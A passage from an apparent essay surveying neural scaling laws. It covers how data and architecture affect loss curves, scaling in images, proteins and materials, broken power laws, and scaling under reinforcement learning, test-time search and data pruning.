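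A model's progress on one kind of text carries over only partly to another. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested models trained on web text with little code, each further reduction in loss on web text reduced the loss on code by less. Training on code itself also gives a smooth curve, which is predicted to level off at a lower loss on code than the curve for models trained on web text.

Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, proposes using the file-compression program gzip to predict a dataset's scaling curve before training a model on it. Pandey generated artificial languages with simpler or more complex grammars, compressed samples of 1,000 token sequences from each, and compared their size before and after. Data from more complex grammars were harder to compress. Some languages were about as compressible as computer code, and others were closer to natural language,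 which compresses less.

Compressibility can't fully explain the slope. Code is more predictable than English, and its curve is slightly steeper in Brandfonbrener's experiments, but in Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments the most predictable text had the shallowest curve. Two texts can also be equally easy to compress for different reasons. One might follow a few rules that apply everywhere and the other thousands of rules that each apply rarely, and the theories of the long tail predict very different slopes for them.

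### Same loss, different abilities

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed both the network and the data to see whether two models with the same loss on general text would also have the same loss on the correct answers to test questions. They used more than 6,000 copies of models saved at various stages of training. The table shows averages over the tests for a 417-million-parameter Llama (a transformer) and a Mamba of almost the same size, after about 8 billion tokens.

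| Training text | Llama, average test loss | Mamba, average test loss |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (a copyright-free version) | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Changing the network moves the average by at most 0.16, while changing the text moves it by as much as 0.87. The same pattern holds throughout training. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues plot test loss against general loss, models trained on the same text lie close to one line, and changing the training text moves them to a different line. Model size, context length and most training settings have almost no effect on which line a model falls on.

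This experiment shows that a given loss means much the same thing in either network, which supports the critic's emphasis on data. It doesn't show how much compute either network needs to reach that loss, because the plot leaves out compute. Two designs could lie on the same line even if one needed a hundred times as much compute as the other to reach each loss. So the experiment doesn't prove that data determine scaling laws, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

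In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

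The two studies made different comparisons, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Gundlach's emphasis on architecture. The oldest recipe Patel and Han used was for GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Their comparison therefore leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest step in Gundlach's. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed dataset, so they couldn't detect gains from better text. Patel and Han also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

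### Which designs the comparisons leave out

None of these experiments supports the broader claim, which the critic in the thread warned about, that it matters little how the whole system learns and acts. Nearly all the language models learned by gradient descent to predict the next token of human text, and their weights stay fixed after training. A system that kept learning while it worked, chose its own experiments or stored its findings in a lasting memory would differ from both LSTMs and transformers in ways that comparing those two cannot measure.

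Even within next-token prediction, training methods could matter more than these results suggest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work by Saunshi and others in which a network starts shallow and gains layers during training. This markedly changed how accurate the network was on tasks at a given perplexity.

Selection also makes the surviving designs look more alike than the full range of possible designs. A laboratory won't spend millions of dollars scaling up a network that has already fallen behind, and a network that becomes unstable at large sizes never produces a point on the curve. Patel and Han think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, which a comparison of small runs doesn't capture. Tay's experiments show a wider range partly because they include designs that most laboratories would have dropped.

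Selection may also hide designs that scale unusually well. If Gundlach's fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer continued down to very small budgets, they would cross at around 10^13 FLOP, and the LSTM would look better below that. A researcher who followed the advice to compare designs at small scale could have rejected the transformer. Some designs today may likewise beat the incumbent only at budgets larger than researchers use for trial runs. Forethought points out that growing compute makes such designs easier to find, because at a large enough scale even a poorly tuned implementation would beat a carefully tuned incumbent.

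### What a new design could do to the trend

Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and the current design follows Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154. One laboratory finds a design that needs a tenth as much compute to reach any given loss, which lowers only the coefficient. Another finds a design that is no better today but raises the exponent to 0.214, the same proportional improvement that Gundlach measured between the LSTM and the modern transformer. The table shows the reducible loss as a percentage of today's.

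| Years from now | Current design | Tenfold saving in compute | Higher exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 1 | 78% | 55% | 71% |
| 3 | 48% | 33% | 36% |
| 5 | 29% | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 8% | 6% | 3% |

The tenfold saving cuts the loss by 30% at once, and progress then continues at the old rate. By AI Impacts' measure, the drop is a discontinuity of about 1.4 years. The higher exponent causes no jump but raises the yearly cut in reducible loss from 22% to 29%. The difference would be hard to notice in the first few months, but the design with the higher exponent overtakes the other after about three years and eight months.

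The higher exponent causes a jump if people discover it late. If laboratories kept scaling the current design for five more years and only then found one with the higher exponent, switching would cut the reducible loss from 29% to 18% of today's level in a single training run, a jump equal to about two years of progress on the old curve. After ten years, the jump would equal about four. Progress would have been smooth until then, and no one could have predicted the drop from the old curve.

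## Do models of images, video, proteins, molecules and robots follow the same curves as text?

The critic in the thread under Kosoy's review thought that smoothness on text would mostly fail to carry over to other domains. We can check this against the scaling laws that researchers have fitted for photographs, videos, proteins, crystals and much else. The answer depends on whether "carry over" refers to the form of the curve (a power law that falls towards a floor), its slope, or the connection between a lower loss and useful results.

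### One kind of network on several kinds of data

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) made the broadest comparison with a single design. It covered transformers trained on images, video, image–caption pairs and mathematics problems, and took its language figures from earlier work at OpenAI. The image, video and mathematics models were nearly identical apart from input length, and ranged from about 10,000 to a billion parameters.

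Every model predicted the next token in a sequence, as language models do. For small images, the tokens were the red, green and blue values of each pixel in turn, so an image 32 pixels square became 3,072 tokens. For video and larger images, a separate network first compressed each frame into 256 tokens and each image into either 256 or 1,024. The table shows the fits of loss against compute, and its last column gives the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute.

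| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 38x | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 76x | 0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | about 1,000x | 0.65 |
| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, as 256 codes | 4.09 | 0.11 | about 550x | 0.64 |
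| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, as 1,024 codes | 3.17 | 0.12 | about 320x | 0.70 |
| Images with captions | 1.93 to 1.97 | 0.15 to 0.16 | 76x to 100x | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | about 140x | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 59x | 0.69 |
| Language | no floor in the fit | 0.048 | – | 0.73 |

A power law with a floor (the irreducible loss) fitted all the new domains closely, even where the reducible loss was much smaller than the floor. The slope listed for language is far shallower than the rest only because its fit has no floor. Hoffmann's later fit for text includes one, and its compute exponent of 0.154 would fall in the middle of the table. Comparisons between studies are rough, but nothing here suggests that text is unusually slow to learn.

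Henighan and colleagues were surprised to find that the exponent relating the best model size to compute was nearly the same in every domain, at about 0.7. That value is doubtful, because they counted parameters much as Kaplan had, and Hoffmann later put the exponent for text close to 0.5. The agreement is also weak evidence that the loss curves have similar slopes. In Hoffmann's formula, the exponent is β/(α+β), which depends only on the ratio of α to β. If both were twice as large in some domain, a laboratory would still divide its compute between model size and data in the same way, but the loss would fall along a slope twice as steep.

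The slopes did differ, most clearly for the pixel images, where the same photographs at three resolutions gave exponents of 0.19, 0.16 and 0.10. The network and the training method stayed the same, so the difference must come from the data. This fits Sharma and Kaplan's account, in which data that can vary in more ways have a smaller exponent. Their rule estimates the dimension of the data manifold as four divided by the exponent, so the fits against model size (0.24, 0.22 and 0.13) would correspond to about 17, 18 and 31 dimensions. The results fit less well with Liu and Gore's universal exponent of one third for parameters, since none of Henighan's domains exceeds 0.24, although training methods have improved since 2020.

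Small differences in slope lead to large differences in compute when the curves are extrapolated far. According to the fits, a model of 8 × 8 images would come within 1 nat per image of perfection at about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The same accuracy would take 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP for 16 × 16 images and about 2 × 10^46 for 32 × 32 images. Practical uses don't require such accurate models of small images, but someone who applied the 8 × 8 estimate to 32 × 32 images would underestimate the compute needed by 23 orders of magnitude.

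### Where Henighan's curves fail

Very small models of video and higher-resolution images did worse than the trend. Henighan and colleagues suspect that a network with 10,000 parameters can't keep track of thousands of positions. A forecast based only on the smallest models would therefore have extrapolated the wrong trend line.

They also left two types of mathematics problem out of the main plots. On these problems, larger models had higher accuracy but worse loss than some smaller ones, and the results would have dominated the trend if included. They disclose the omission, which is probably reasonable, but it makes the smooth curve for mathematics partly a product of selection.

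The floor for mathematics is also odd. The answer to each problem follows from the question, so a perfect solver would have zero loss, yet the estimated floor is 0.14 nats in the fit against compute and 0.28 in the fit against model size. These test problems were harder than the training problems, so the floor may reflect what a model can learn from easier examples. If so, a different training set could bring the loss below it.

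A more general problem is that the fits contradict each other when extended far enough. One fit gives the lowest loss a model can reach with a given amount of data. Another gives the loss for a given amount of compute, and a third implies how much data the best run uses at that budget. At large enough budgets, the loss predicted from compute is lower than the loss that amount of data allows, so at least one of the power laws has to break before that point. Henighan's separate fits all looked excellent within their range, and they didn't show which would break. Hoffmann's formula avoids the contradiction by covering model size and data in a single equation.

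### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters and train a language model on it. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that the loss of these models typically follows a power law very closely, and that they still appear undertrained after an amount of training that would be enough for a text model.

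*Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) reports a less tidy result, a plateau in training loss. After one pass through a reduced dataset, its 35-million-parameter model had a perplexity comparable to those of ESM-2, with 15 billion parameters, and xTrimoPGLM, with 100 billion. Either the curve is so flat that the extra size helps little, or the developers of the larger models trained them inefficiently. Serrano and colleagues suggest the second explanation.

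*ProteomeLM*, which models all of an organism's proteins together, trained networks of four sizes on 160 million proteins, going through the data 210 times. The loss followed a scaling law from 5.6 million to 112 million parameters, but at 328 million it stopped improving and in some cases got worse. Other arrangements of layers at the largest size behaved similarly, and the paper concludes that the network had too little data and was overfitting, or memorising its training examples. Hoffmann's formula predicts that loss will level off when data run short, but it can't produce a rise, because it describes training on fresh text rather than many passes through the same data.

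Some of the exponents for proteins are also less certain than they look. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) fits its curves without a floor, so its exponents may be too low, as Pythia's were. The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't check how a floor would change the results.

### Lower loss, worse predictions

Biologists can use a language model to predict which mutations damage a protein. The model assigns a probability to the natural sequence and to the mutated one. If the mutated sequence is much less likely, the mutation is probably harmful.

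In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well six ESM-2 models predicted the effects of mutations, using 154 sets of laboratory measurements. The models ranged from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, and larger ones gave natural proteins higher probabilities, as expected from a scaling law. But the model with 650 million parameters predicted the effects of mutations better than those with 3 billion and 15 billion.

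Protein models predict the effects of mutations best when the probability they give the natural sequence is neither too low nor too high. A model that has learned almost nothing gives all 20 amino acids similar probabilities at every position, so it rates every mutation as harmless. If a model puts nearly all the probability on the natural sequence, every alternative gets a probability near zero and is rated as disastrous. In PTEN, a heavily studied protein, about a fifth of mutations are harmful. Predictions from the 150-million-parameter model had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects on cell growth, while those from the smallest and largest models had correlations below 0.3.

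Across all the proteins, predictions were best when the model's loss on the natural sequence was about 1.2 nats per amino acid, meaning it typically gave the correct amino acid a probability of about 0.3. Near that loss, model size hardly mattered. Chance can move a protein's loss toward or away from that value. Among five models with the same design and data but different random starting points, the loss differed by more than 0.5 nats on about a tenth of the proteins.

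As the models became more certain, they kept getting better at ranking different substitutions at a single position. But they got worse at telling sensitive positions from insensitive ones, which contributes more to the overall score. Hou and colleagues found the same rise and fall in several other families of general protein models, but not in simpler models fitted to one protein family at a time.

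Some evidence points the other way. In *RITA* (2022), predictions of mutation effects improved with model size up to the largest model, which had 1.2 billion parameters. *ProtLingo* (2026) found that larger conventional models generally scored best on two mutation benchmarks. In *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2*, larger models were marginally better at predicting an antibody's stability under heat, but no better at predicting how well it binds or whether it clumps together.

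Unbalanced scaling may be part of the problem. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* notes that the training data for ESM-2 did not grow with the models, and more data might move the peak to a larger model size. But the larger models did get better at predicting natural sequences, so it isn't obvious that getting better still would help with a task that needs something else. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (July 2025) reports no known comprehensive study of how the amount of training data affects these predictions.

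Loss can also understate progress. Henighan and colleagues further trained their models of 32 × 32 images to classify what the images showed. The classification error rate kept falling as a power law in model size, even at sizes where the loss from modelling the images had almost reached its floor. The last small fraction of that loss evidently contained much of the information a classifier needs. So near the floor, a further drop in loss can go with much better performance on images, but it can hurt performance on proteins.

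### Molecules and materials

Chemists can write molecules as strings of characters too. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, describes a 2023 study in which Frey and colleagues varied the size of chemical language models over many orders of magnitude. With the largest dataset, the exponent for model size was about 0.17, so each doubling of model size cut the loss by about 11%.

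Architecture matters more for interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. According to *Position*, their scaling depends on the design and on how much physics the designer has built in, such as the fact that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a network in which each atom receives information only from its nearest neighbours. No amount of data will teach that network about effects that involve more distant atoms. Its error would level off smoothly at what looked like an irreducible floor, then start falling again once someone changed the network.

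Even "data" has no settled meaning in this field. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) measures data by the number of different atomic structures in the training set. If a laboratory enlarged a dataset with slightly disturbed copies of the same crystal, counting examples would give a different exponent from counting distinct materials.

In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025), networks learn to estimate the physical parameters of magnets. Their error falls as a power law in the number of training examples, most clearly up to 28,672, and the exponent tends to increase with network size. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because the fits don't include a minimum error that remains however much data is added. This minimum is higher for small networks, which makes their curves look shallower.

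*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compares four formulas for the error of networks that predict optical properties. An ordinary power law with a floor best described how the error changed as the network grew. But as the dataset grew, the error followed one slope at first and a different slope later.

*Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) applies Hoffmann's equation for text, unchanged, to a model of gene activity in individual cells. This shows how readily researchers now assume that the form carries over, but fitting an equation doesn't test it against the alternatives.

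### Broken power laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a general formula for curves that change slope. With a single break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the quantity that grows (parameters, data or compute), y is the error and a is its floor. When x is much smaller than d, the last bracket is close to 1, and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. The exponent changes to c₀ + c₁ when x is much larger than d, and the constant f sets how abrupt this break is. Suppose a = 0, c₀ = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.4. A hundredfold increase in x then lowers the error by 37% well before the break and by 90% well after it.

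Each additional break in the curve requires another bracketed term in the formula. Unlike an ordinary power law, the formula can describe a curve that stays flat and then drops sharply, or one that improves and then gets worse.

To test it, Caballero and colleagues hid the results at the largest scales, fitted several formulas to the rest and compared their predictions with the hidden results. On 72 image-classification tasks, the broken power law gave the best prediction 69% of the time and an ordinary power law with a floor 4% of the time. On 20 language tasks, the figures were 75% and 5%. The improvement could be large: for one network on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the typical prediction error fell from about 14% to 0.7%.

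But the language tasks included the next-token loss of five text models, for which the ordinary power law was already accurate to within 0.2%. Breaks mattered much more for the classification tasks, which measured how often a model gets the right answer. The flexible formula sometimes did worse than the ordinary one. On one test with photographs from the Caltech101 collection, its predictions were off by about 24%, compared with 13% for the ordinary formula.

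The scaling curve for text isn't perfectly straight either. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits language-model loss with a floor plus two power laws in compute. As long as both terms are positive, the combined slope can only become shallower, because the term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. This kind of break slows progress gradually and can't produce a sudden drop in loss.

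An ordinary power law with a floor has three constants to estimate, a curve with one break has six, and each further break adds three more. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough breaks, their formula can fit any smooth curve. A good fit is therefore no evidence of an underlying law, and only accurate predictions of points held out of the fit are strong evidence for one.

A small experiment on arithmetic shows a hard limit to such predictions. A transformer learned to add four-digit numbers using between 144 and 1,008 training examples, and each point on the curve averaged more than 1,000 runs. At around 415 examples, the error began to fall much more steeply. The formula could predict the rest of the curve only if it had results from runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, it needed results from at least 415, because the earlier part of the curve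 contained no usable sign of the break. If a sharp break lies far beyond the largest experiment, Caballero and colleagues know of no way to predict what happens after it.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) calls such extrapolations inherently uncertain and criticises the habit of drawing a single best curve. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues have since extended the formula in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) to cases where model size, data and training time all vary at once, and added a separate term for overfitting. The extended formula could describe a reversal like ProteomeLM's, but it has even more constants.

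### What carries over from text

The next table compares the domains. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The figures for code and speech come from the Brandfonbrener and Hestness experiments described earlier.

| Data | Source | What grew (orders of magnitude) | Measure | Exponent | Does a power law fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and video | Henighan and colleagues | Network size (about 5) | Loss | 0.13 to 0.24 | Yes, with a floor, except for tiny networks |
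| Code | Brandfonbrener and colleagues | Network size (1.9) and amount of code | Loss | 0.230 in compute | Yes, with a floor |
| Speech | Hestness and colleagues | Amount of training data | Recognition error | 0.299 | Yes |
| Proteins | *ProteomeLM* | Network size (1.8) | Loss | No single value | For 1.3 orders, then the loss stops improving |
| Effects of mutations | Hou and colleagues | Network size (3.3) | Correlation with experiments | No single value | No, it rises and then falls |
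| Molecules | *Position* | Network size (many) | Loss | 0.17 | Yes |
| Magnets | *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* | Number of examples (several) | Estimation error | Rises with network size | Yes, most clearly up to 28,672 examples |
| Optical properties | *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* | Number of examples | Prediction error | Changes at a break | Only with a break |

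Loss falls smoothly in domains that have little in common with text, usually as a power law and sometimes with a bend, so the critic was mostly wrong about the form of the curve. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) explains this the same way the long-tail theories do, but adds that the architecture and training method must be good enough to reveal the pattern in the data.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists three requirements for this: data with an almost continuous supply of harder and rarer patterns, a network that can represent them, and training that remains stable. Several of the failures match an unmet requirement. ProteomeLM ran out of data, and an interatomic potential that uses only neighbouring atoms can't represent the effects of more distant ones. Four-digit addition is close to a single skill, so Michaud's theory would predict a sharp break.

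The evidence for robots is weaker. Caballero and colleagues report accurate extrapolations, both in situations like those in training and in new ones, but they chose nearly all their plots to include the region around a break. Their results suggest that robots' performance changes smoothly enough to predict over a short distance, but don't establish that it follows the same simple law as text.

The critic was right that the slope doesn't carry over, since even changing an image's resolution changes it. But these differences in slope have only a modest effect on the speed of progress. If compute for each domain grew fivefold a year, halving the reducible loss would take about 2.3 years for Henighan's smallest images, 3.1 for video and 4.3 for the 32 × 32 images. Faster growth in compute would shorten these times. A shortage of data would lengthen them, and few fields have nearly as much data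 as the internet supplies for text.

The connection between loss and usefulness carries over least well from text to other data. A biologist could not have told from ESM-2's loss curve that the 15-billion-parameter model predicts the effects of mutations worse than a model less than a twentieth of its size. Models in a new domain could therefore be more or less useful than people expect, even if their loss falls smoothly.

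Published results probably make scaling look more regular than it is. Researchers whose models don't improve with scale have less reason to write a paper about scaling, and companies have even less reason to publicise an expensive failure. Many of the curves outside text also cover a narrow range of scales. The ProteomeLM results, for example, would have shown a clean scaling law if they had stopped at 112 million parameters.

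## Does smoothness survive when models learn from rewards, self-play or selected data?

The best-tested scaling laws relate a model's size and the amount of text it trains on to its loss on other text from the same source. Since GPT-3, AI companies have used "scaling" much more loosely, to cover larger networks, more text, better text, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before an answer. All of these have improved models, but a scaling law requires a measured curve that predicts the results of larger runs, and few such curves exist outside pretraining.

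Pretraining scaling laws are also limited because they predict average loss over all the training data. Web pages contain far more celebrity gossip than research mathematics, so a model's loss can keep falling as it grows while its mathematics barely improves. Laboratories respond by changing the data mixture, and each new mixture has a different scaling curve.

### When the model makes its own data

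In pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the model does. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The updated model then produces the next batch of experience. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that different scaling laws may apply because the data keep changing with the model's behaviour.

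This loop can stall learning or speed it up. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each mathematics problem and learns by comparing its successes with its failures. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 98% chance of failing all 16, which leaves it no successes to learn from. If it solves a problem once in ten attempts, it has an 81% chance of at least one success. Once it succeeds every time, it has no failures to compare and stops learning from that problem. Progress therefore depends on how many problems the model solves only some of the time, and a small gain in ability can add many more to that group.

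Rewards are also a less natural measure than loss. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) note in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that an average score of 5 or 10 takes some ability to aim and dodge, but 15 or 20 takes little more. The score can therefore rise sharply while skill improves steadily.

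### Smooth skill and uneven scores

In board games, the curves can be very regular. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, using its network to judge them. The search finds better moves than the network would alone. AlphaZero then trains the network to choose the moves the search found, which makes later searches stronger. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models this way to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of the board.

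Jones rated the models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. With very little training compute, even the best models played no better than randomly. Beyond that point, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until it levelled off at perfect play. Jones had wondered whether ratings would spike when a model discovered a key insight, but found no spikes. Results from small boards also predicted those on larger ones.

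On that slope, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. Jones, crediting Christiano, notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Skill at Hex might then consist of a large pool of strategies, none of them decisive, much as many small skills add up to a smooth loss in Michaud's account. Jones treated the match as a coincidence for the time being, since nobody had checked other games.

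The flat start is less reassuring. Each extra row and column quadruples the compute a model needs to play better than randomly, so a 9 × 9 board takes about 4,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Someone who trained models on the 9 × 9 board with less compute than that would see no progress.

For single-agent reinforcement learning, Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute required to reach that score with any model in a family. The best attainable intrinsic performance rises smoothly with compute by definition, so that curve is not evidence that ability improves smoothly. They found that intrinsic performance depends on network size and the amount of play through two power laws, combined much as in Kaplan's law for text. After an early stretch of training, this held in three simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game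 Dota 2 and a toy task with handwritten digits. The exponents depended mostly on the domain. In the toy task, counting rewards further into the future mainly changed the coefficient.

Zheng and colleagues tried a different measure for single-player games. They compared pairs of agents on the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. The agents' Elo ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, a survival game. An agent with ten times the compute would win about 80% of the time, compared with 95% in Hex. The researchers could extend the line to forecast Elo at up to a hundred times more compute, but the ordinary score did not extrapolate.

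But a tournament records only who won. An agent that always scores 21 beats one that always scores 20 in every game, and so would an agent that always scores 200. A steady rise in Elo therefore doesn't rule out a jump in scores, which may be what people care about.

The Craftax trend also obscures an irregularity in the best network size, which shrank over part of the range as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference, in which progress on one part of a task holds back learning on the others. They argue that arbitrary environments need not have scaling laws.

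Depending on a game's rules, making a model larger can even make it play worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) studied AlphaZero models of many sizes on four board games. In Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength followed a power law in network size. In Checkers and in Oware, a West African game of capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size and then abruptly fell. Oware models trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the limit.

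Neumann and Gros trace the reversal to how often each position comes up. Games branch out from the same starting position, so openings are common and later positions increasingly rare. But in Checkers and Oware, few pieces remain at the end, which leaves fewer possible positions and makes some simple endings very common too. The largest Oware network kept improving at these endings while forgetting openings it had already learned, even though openings matter more. They suspect this happens because the value of an opening keeps shifting as play improves, while an ending that is already decided keeps the same value.

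Neumann and Gros's results partly support Michaud's theory, since the networks predicted common positions best. But in Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of positions falls with an exponent of only 0.8 to 1.0, and Michaud's formula produces a power law in network size only if the exponent is above 1. They regard positions as only a stand-in for skills, so the mismatch doesn't refute the theory, but it leaves the smooth curves in those games without a full explanation.

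### S-curves and ceilings

When laboratories train language models on rewards, they usually measure the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this pass rate with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model goes from 10% of its possible gain at M/3 to 90% at 3M, so most of the rise happens over a ninefold increase in compute.

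Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted two kinds of curve to results from the first half of the run and compared the curves' ceilings.

| GPU-hours used in the fit | Ceiling from a power law | Ceiling from an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The two formulas become the same close to the ceiling but differ earlier in the curve. With a power law, each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, while on an S-curve the gains first grow and then shrink. A forecaster who extends an S-curve in a straight line will therefore predict too little progress from the early part and too much from the steep middle.

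The ceiling also differs from the irreducible loss of text. These problems have right answers, so the missing 35% reflects the limits of the model and the training method rather than unpredictable data. Khatri and colleagues found that, in one comparison, computing the network's final scores at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches, longer reasoning and a larger model also raised it, while many other changes affected only how fast a run approached it. Some methods that looked better early had lower ceilings. Progress over the years would then follow a series of S-curves, and its smoothness would depend on how often researchers find ways to raise the ceiling.

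This evidence is narrower than the evidence for pretraining. Each curve describes one model trained on one set of problems and tested on problems from the same collection. The forecast for the largest run extrapolated to only twice the compute, whereas OpenAI forecast aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth of its compute.

A ceiling is also hard to see in advance. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in two separate runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics with some coding problems. An S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute often fitted the results almost equally well. Their theory explains this, because either curve closely approximates the same learning process over a limited range. When they extended both runs to nearly twice the compute, the mathematics-only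 run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off. Forecasts held up well in mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning.

Reinforcement learning could also produce a burst of fast progress, even if ability is a smooth function of compute, because companies can scale it up quickly from a small base. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and OpenAI raised its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A company that starts at 3.75% can multiply its reinforcement-learning compute by about 27 before it matches pretraining, without waiting for a much bigger data centre. The burst would fade once reinforcement learning took up a large share of total compute, because it could then grow only as fast as the total.

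### Spending compute on the answer

Companies can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer, search further or try several times. In Hex, Jones found that ten times as much training replaces about fifteen times as much search during play. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Using about fifteen times as much search per move could therefore give someone today the level of play that would otherwise arrive 17 months later. This supports the gradualist's argument, since an expensive version of an ability would appear before a cheap one. The support is limited, though, because the benefit of extra search eventually levelled off for any one Hex network.

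For language models, the simplest method is to sample many answers. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, this probability is 63% for 100 attempts and almost 100% for 1,000. The chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with N, but p varies across the problems in a test. Neumann and Gros cite a proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues that the average chance of failure can then follow a power law, if enough problems have a very low p. Sampling many answers is useful only if something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct one.

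Reinforcement learning can make repeated attempts less valuable. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and after training it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 50%, but over 1,024 attempts it falls from almost 100% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues often saw milder versions of this, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics instead raised success both on one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and over 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming-contest problems, adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change. A curve for answering-time compute measured before training may therefore be no guide to performance afterwards.

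### Choosing and generating data

Selecting data can change the form of the scaling law as well as its constants. For example, a model might have to find the cut-off between "no" and "yes" on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty random labelled examples leave a gap of about 0.1 in which the cut-off could lie. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the gap, so the error follows a power law. If each new example instead falls in the middle of the remaining gap, it halves the gap by itself. The error then falls exponentially, and twenty examples narrow the gap to about a millionth.

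Ben Sorscher and colleagues applied a similar idea to neural networks in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). In their theory, error can fall faster than a power law if a laboratory ranks its examples well by difficulty and keeps a smaller share of them as the collection grows. They also saw this in experiments on image classification. But pruning only discards examples, so a laboratory would still have to look through something like a million random ones to find one within a millionth of the cut-off. The method mainly saves training compute and won't help much with a shortage of text.

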